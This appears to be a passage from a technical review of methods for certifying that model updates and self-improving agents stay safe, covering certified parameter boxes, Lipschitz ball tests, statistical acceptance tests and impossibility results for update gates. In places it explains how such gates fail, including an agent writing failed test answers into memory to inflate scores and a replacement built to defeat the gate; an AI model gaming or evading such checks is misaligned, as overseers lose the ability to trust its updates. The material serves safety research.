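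They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. School maths improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but those settings raised the web-text loss and worsened general knowledge, measured by MMLU. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%, at a learning rate of 0.00003. This suggests that a measurement at the start can help to choose the data, but the experiment used only one model and didn't measure any safety property.

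If the aligned model is exactly optimal for a safety skill, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* assumes, any step in a sensitive direction raises the safety loss. The relative critical sharpness is then infinite, even if the harm is negligible. To use the measure for safety, a developer would need to set a tolerance for the increase in loss and find the largest step that stays within it.

The descent lemma for f puts no limit on G. If G is itself L-smooth with constant L_G, applying the lemma's argument to G gives

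G(new) ≤ G(old) − η∇G · d + (L_G/2)η²‖d‖²

The middle term can raise G no matter how smooth both losses are. A developer can eliminate this term by removing the component of d along ∇G before every step. If the run then covers a total distance D in N equal steps, G rises by at most L_G D²/(2N). With L_G = 100 and D = 1, this bound is 0.05 for 1,000 steps and 0.0005 for 100,000.

Correcting the update at every step keeps working as the gradients change direction, unlike a single correction at the start. But it requires the exact gradient of G at each step and a reliable value for L_G, and it protects only the prompts that G includes. A model could satisfy the bound on a refusal benchmark and still give malicious answers to harmless questions.

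## Guarantees that compute or test instead of assuming smoothness

The bounds on refusals in the last section depend on a smoothness constant that nobody knows for a large network. A developer can do without this constant by calculating how badly any model with parameters in a chosen set could behave, or by testing each new model before using it.

### Certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate. Their certified region is a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current model and satisfies

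expected φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where φ is the score to protect (lower is better) and δ is its limit. If every update ends inside T, every updated model meets the limit, whatever data or training method produced it. Researchers know a safety basin only from the points they sampled, but a certificate covers every point in the region.

Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the team considers only boxes, in which each parameter has its own lower and upper limit. Interval arithmetic then bounds the outputs of all the models in the box at once. For example, a neuron might have inputs 1 and 2, a first weight between 0.4 and 0.6, a second weight between −0.3 and −0.1, and a bias fixed at 0.3. The first input contributes 0.4 to 0.6 and the second −0.6 to −0.2, so the total is between 0.1 and 0.7. ReLU leaves that range unchanged. If the next layer multiplies the result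 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the product is between 0.09 and 0.77. The team's formula uses midpoints and half-widths, which gives a slightly wider range of 0.03 to 0.77 but takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

At the output, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than all of these, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is therefore a lower limit on the measured accuracy of every model in the box.

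This only requires the activation functions to be non-decreasing, not smooth, so that applying them to both ends of a range gives the new range. ReLU's kink is acceptable, and even a jump would be. For example, a step at zero turns the range −0.1 to 0.1 into 0 to 1. Some activation functions common in language models dip slightly before they rise, so they need extra handling.

The certificate is computed from a finite sample, so it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the certified accuracy has to exceed the required accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The same sample is enough for every model in the box, because the calculation already assumes the worst weights for each example. However, the inequality requires examples that were not used to choose the box.

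### Finding a useful box

To find a large box, the method maximises

size of the box + λ(δ − worst-case score)

The search alternates between widening the box and adjusting λ, a penalty that grows while the box breaks the limit. Accuracy is a step function with no slope to follow, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. The final certificate uses accuracy itself, so a poor search can produce a box that is too small or fails its final check, but it can't produce a false certificate.

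A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search. Later iterations mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affect the output. Their method therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them when training on the second task.

The method keeps an update inside the box by setting any weight that would pass a limit to that limit. For example, if training would move a weight to 0.75 and its upper limit is 0.6, the method sets it to 0.6. When a model has learned several tasks, its weights have to stay inside the boxes for all of them.

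The team tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, divided into five tasks of two digits each. They certified an entire small network, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Its average accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. But a box can leave the network little room to learn new tasks. In the hardest version, where the network must choose among all the digits seen so far, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the team used sample data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free. The guarantee for the first task holds either way, but the improvement depends on knowing roughly what the next task will be.

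In the other experiments, they certified only a classifier on top of fixed features. On CIFAR-10, they trained an image network on the first task, then froze everything except its final classifier. Accuracy was again competitive with the standard methods. When the task was only to decide whether an image showed an animal, accuracy was consistently higher than theirs, although the guaranteed accuracy was lower than what those methods actually achieved.

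For hate speech, they trained a linear classifier on text features from five existing language models, then updated it on five other datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the box and sometimes matched or beat a standard baseline. The certificates guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy. A sentiment classifier trained on English reviews and updated on other languages gave similar results. The language models never changed, so these results don't show that anyone can certify an update to a language model.

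### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each score in a linear classifier with fixed inputs, because each weight appears only once. In a deeper network, several neurons depend on the same earlier weights, but interval arithmetic treats those neurons as independent. For example, h − h is always zero, but if h lies between 0.1 and 0.7, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6.

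These errors multiply from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Interval arithmetic assumes that every input is wrong in the most damaging direction, so each layer makes the range 10 times as wide, and five layers make it 100,000 times as wide. Independent errors would mostly cancel and typically not grow.

The early layers are affected most because their ranges pass through all the later layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that their method could in principle cover a model of any size, but that in a deep enough network the early layers may become effectively frozen.

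### Certifying a policy in every dangerous state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning. A developer first labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then searches for a box in which every policy's preferred action is safe in every state that has an unsafe action.

The search again needs a smooth substitute, which here is the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and their total probability exceeds 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25. The preferred action must therefore be safe. In general, if any state has at most M safe actions, the total must exceed M/(1 + M) in every state the method checks.

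The theorem makes four assumptions: there are finitely many states and actions, every dangerous state has a safe action, the original policy passes the test, and the deployed agent always takes its preferred action. The last assumption would undermine a smoothness proof, but here no change of ranking within the box can put an unsafe action first. An agent that samples its actions could still draw an unsafe one.

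The team tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one layout and adapted it to another with PPO. The table compares their method with PPO alone and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task.

| Average over repeated runs | PPO | PPO with EWC | SafeAdapt |
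|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid: dangerous states handled safely, old layout | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 4×4 grid: safe episodes, old layout | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4 grid: success on new layout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 grid: dangerous states handled safely, old layout | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| 8×8 grid: safe episodes, old layout | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8 grid: success on new layout | 100% | 100% | 88% |

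The first rows show why an average over states is a poor measure of safety. PPO alone still handled 88% of dangerous states safely, but only 10% of its episodes were safe. The certificate covers only the old layout and does not guarantee safety on the new one.

The largest policy had two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 73,000 parameters. Besides their size, language models pose another obstacle because the method lists every dangerous state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts.

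### The Lipschitz ball test

Scrivens's test accepts an update if the new model is within a distance m/L of a model known to be safe, where m is the safety margin and L is a Lipschitz constant. Such an update changes the safety measure by less than L × m/L = m. The test still needs L, but only for one safety measure near one model. For an existing model, a developer has to calculate or estimate L.

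Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, training only 147,456 adapter parameters. "Safe" meant that perplexity on ordinary text stayed below 32.6. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. The fine-tuned model's perplexity was 16.3, which left a margin of m = 16.31. With the estimated L of 0.168, m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the adapter's parameter vector, which made it 2.53.

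All 50 random changes inside this radius kept perplexity below the limit, but this hardly tests the estimate of L, because at a radius of 2.53 the guarantee would hold for any L up to 6.4, which is 38 times the estimate. Of 100 random changes outside the radius, eight broke the limit, all of them more than 1.5 radii away. If L were 0.168 everywhere, no change shorter than 97 could break the limit. Unless all eight were at least 38 radii away, the estimate is wrong outside the radius, and the test was reliable only because of the cap. Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, since a model could stop refusing harmful requests without predicting ordinary text any worse.

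The 100 random probes used for the estimate are also likely to miss the steepest direction. A typical probe measures only about 0.26% of the steepest slope, and the best of the 100 would measure only about 0.7%. The safety factor of five raises that to 3.6%, so the steepest slope could still be 28 times the estimate. Backpropagation could give the exact slope of perplexity at the starting model, but not the steepest slope elsewhere in the ball.

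Scrivens argues that a conditional guarantee of this kind still differs fundamentally from a classifier that usually recognises unsafe updates. Better estimation can correct a wrong L, whereas a classifier must make some errors if safe and unsafe updates look alike. This is a fair point about what further research could achieve, but a developer using the test today still has to rely on the current estimate of L.

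In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) derives L mathematically for smaller networks that steer a simulated robot around obstacles. Here, m is the closest the robot comes to an obstacle.

| Parameters | Margin m | L from random probes | Derived L | Radius with derived L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.6 | 54 | 0.0090 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 9.3 | 560 | 0.00085 |
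| 5,760 | 0.381 | 7.2 | 2,223 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.5 | 6,533 | 0.00003 |

The derived constant grows about 120-fold from the smallest network to the largest, while the estimate barely changes. As the networks grow, the derived bounds may be getting looser, the probes may be missing more of the slope, or both. Every random change that Scrivens tested inside the balls was safe, but random tests can miss unsafe changes, just as random probes can miss steep slopes.

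Estimated constants failed in one experiment, where a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles while its controller improved through a series of balls, each centred on a newly checked model. Four of the five runs had no errors, but in the fifth the test accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks, even though Scrivens had multiplied the estimated L by 2.5.

Scrivens also gives a formula for transformers. For GPT-2, it yields a radius of about 0.00018 per layer, which is enough for three or four training steps. Even this radius is probably too large, because the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by those of all later layers, and the published radii leave out this product. If each of the eleven layers after the first only doubled a change, the first layer's constant would be 2,048 times as large.

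The largest trial fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with an estimated L. The ball test accepted 158 of 200 steps on distance alone, and the other 42 models all passed a check with ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball test accepted 151 steps on distance alone. The check rejected 20 of the other 49 models, and the final model was not safe by the check's standard. Accepting the 151 steps without checking them saved a great deal of testing, but their safety depends entirely on the estimated L.

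### Accepting updates by test

A developer can avoid L altogether by testing every updated model on fresh samples. Suppose each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of N independent answers exceeds the true mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). To keep that chance below β, the developer needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, N is about 15,000 answers. If 1,000 updates must share the 5% risk, each gets β = 0.00005 and needs about 50,000 answers. The number of answers per update grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, but 1,000 updates still require about 50 million answers in total. N grows much faster as ε shrinks, quadrupling each time ε is halved.

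This guarantee holds no matter how abruptly the model changed, so expert routing, rounding and greedy decoding do not invalidate it. It suits agents that improve themselves by rewriting their prompts, memory and tools, because no parameters change and smoothness has no clear meaning there.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a test for such agents. TRUST runs the old and updated agents on the same questions and keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. A simple version multiplies the evidence by 1.5 when the updated agent does better on a question and by 0.5 when it does worse. If the update makes no real difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A test with a 5% error rate therefore accepts the update when the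 evidence reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

TRUST limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that lower the agent's true score by ε or more. It allows a higher error rate in later rounds if it has already accepted many updates, since one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. Across three benchmarks and two language models, a simple rule kept every update that scored higher, and 45.59% of those updates made the agent worse. With TRUST, the share was 2.78%, and the agents gained 24.84 percentage points on average, more than with the other methods tested.

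A low false evolution rate is weaker than a safe-update guarantee. A rate of 5% allows five bad updates in 100, and a catastrophic update counts the same as a slightly harmful one. Losses smaller than ε don't count at all, so with ε set at 1 percentage point, 100 accepted updates could each lower the agent's performance by 0.9 points without violating the guarantee. An earlier method, SGM, controls the chance of accepting any bad update, but Gao and colleagues say that such strictness can also block useful ones.

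Tests of this kind have other limits:

- Rare harms need huge samples. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million answers, a developer needs about three million answers without one. An average score measured to within 0.01 reveals almost nothing about it.
- Reused test questions lose their value. An agent that sees which questions it failed can write their answers into its memory, which raises its test score but doesn't help with new questions. TRUST demands more evidence from reused questions, but its proof assumes that the developer has set this correction high enough.
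- The results apply only to the conditions tested. If users ask different questions, or if the agent gets new tools, the old sample no longer represents its work.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors drift in a model's answers instead. Its drift score combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. Qwen3-8B went through up to 20 rounds of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks, and the method was designed to stop if drift exceeded 0.44. Scores rose by 18.3% on code but only 3.8% on truthfulness. Average drift on the truthfulness tasks was 0.354, which was within the limit, yet the team counted 170 violations of their rules, 91 of them fabrications.

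Sahoo and colleagues prove that their drift score is Lipschitz in the model's responses, so similar responses get similar scores. The proof does not bound how much the responses change when the parameters change, so a small update could still cause a large jump in drift.

### What no gate can do

Two results from 2026 prove, under specific assumptions, that certain procedures for accepting updates cannot work. Scrivens considers a classifier that accepts or rejects each proposed update based on some of the update's features. Over an endless series of proposals, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update should have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a safe one should have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

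Suppose the classifier uses one number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 for unsafe updates and 1 for safe ones. A cutoff that accepts 5% of unsafe updates accepts 26% of safe ones. A cutoff that accepts one unsafe update in a million accepts 87 safe ones in a million. More generally, if δ is the share of unsafe updates accepted, the share of safe updates accepted is at most Cδᵇ, where C and b are constants and b is below 1. Scrivens shows that when δ shrinks like 1/n², or any other power that gives a finite sum, the shares of safe updates accepted also have a finite sum.

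The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the classifier sees, and that this overlap does not change over time. It does not cover error rates that fall more slowly than any such power but still have a finite sum. A developer can avoid the assumption of constant overlap by collecting more evidence for each new update. With Hoeffding's inequality and an error rate of 0.05/(n(n + 1)) for the nth update, the total risk stays below 5% forever, and the millionth update needs about 153,000 answers. A safe update that clears the limit by a fixed margin would still have a good chance of passing.

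Scrivens concludes that developers should verify updates instead of classifying them, though the ball test is also a rule that accepts or rejects parameters, much like a classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to the ball test because a valid ball contains no unsafe models, which violates the overlap assumption. The ball must also be large enough to contain useful updates. For a 240-parameter controller, the test accepted essentially no proposals of the size Scrivens had used for the classifiers, and it worked only when the proposals were about 30 times smaller.

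Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a different limit, which applies to agents that can run any program. They define a gate as a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement, and prove that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is wrong. The limit still holds if the gate can use randomness and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

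This does not rule out safe-update guarantees, because a gate can be safe without accepting every improvement, as with certified regions. The proof also assumes that replacements can run the gate and that programs have no time limit, whereas a neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation per token.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both safe and complete if it evaluates behaviour over a limited period and chooses from a finite list of proposals. But the guarantee covers only that period. Suppose a gate tests an agent's first hour of work, and each update raises the agent's score by one point in that hour but lowers it by two in the next. The gate would accept every update, even though each one makes the agent worse overall.
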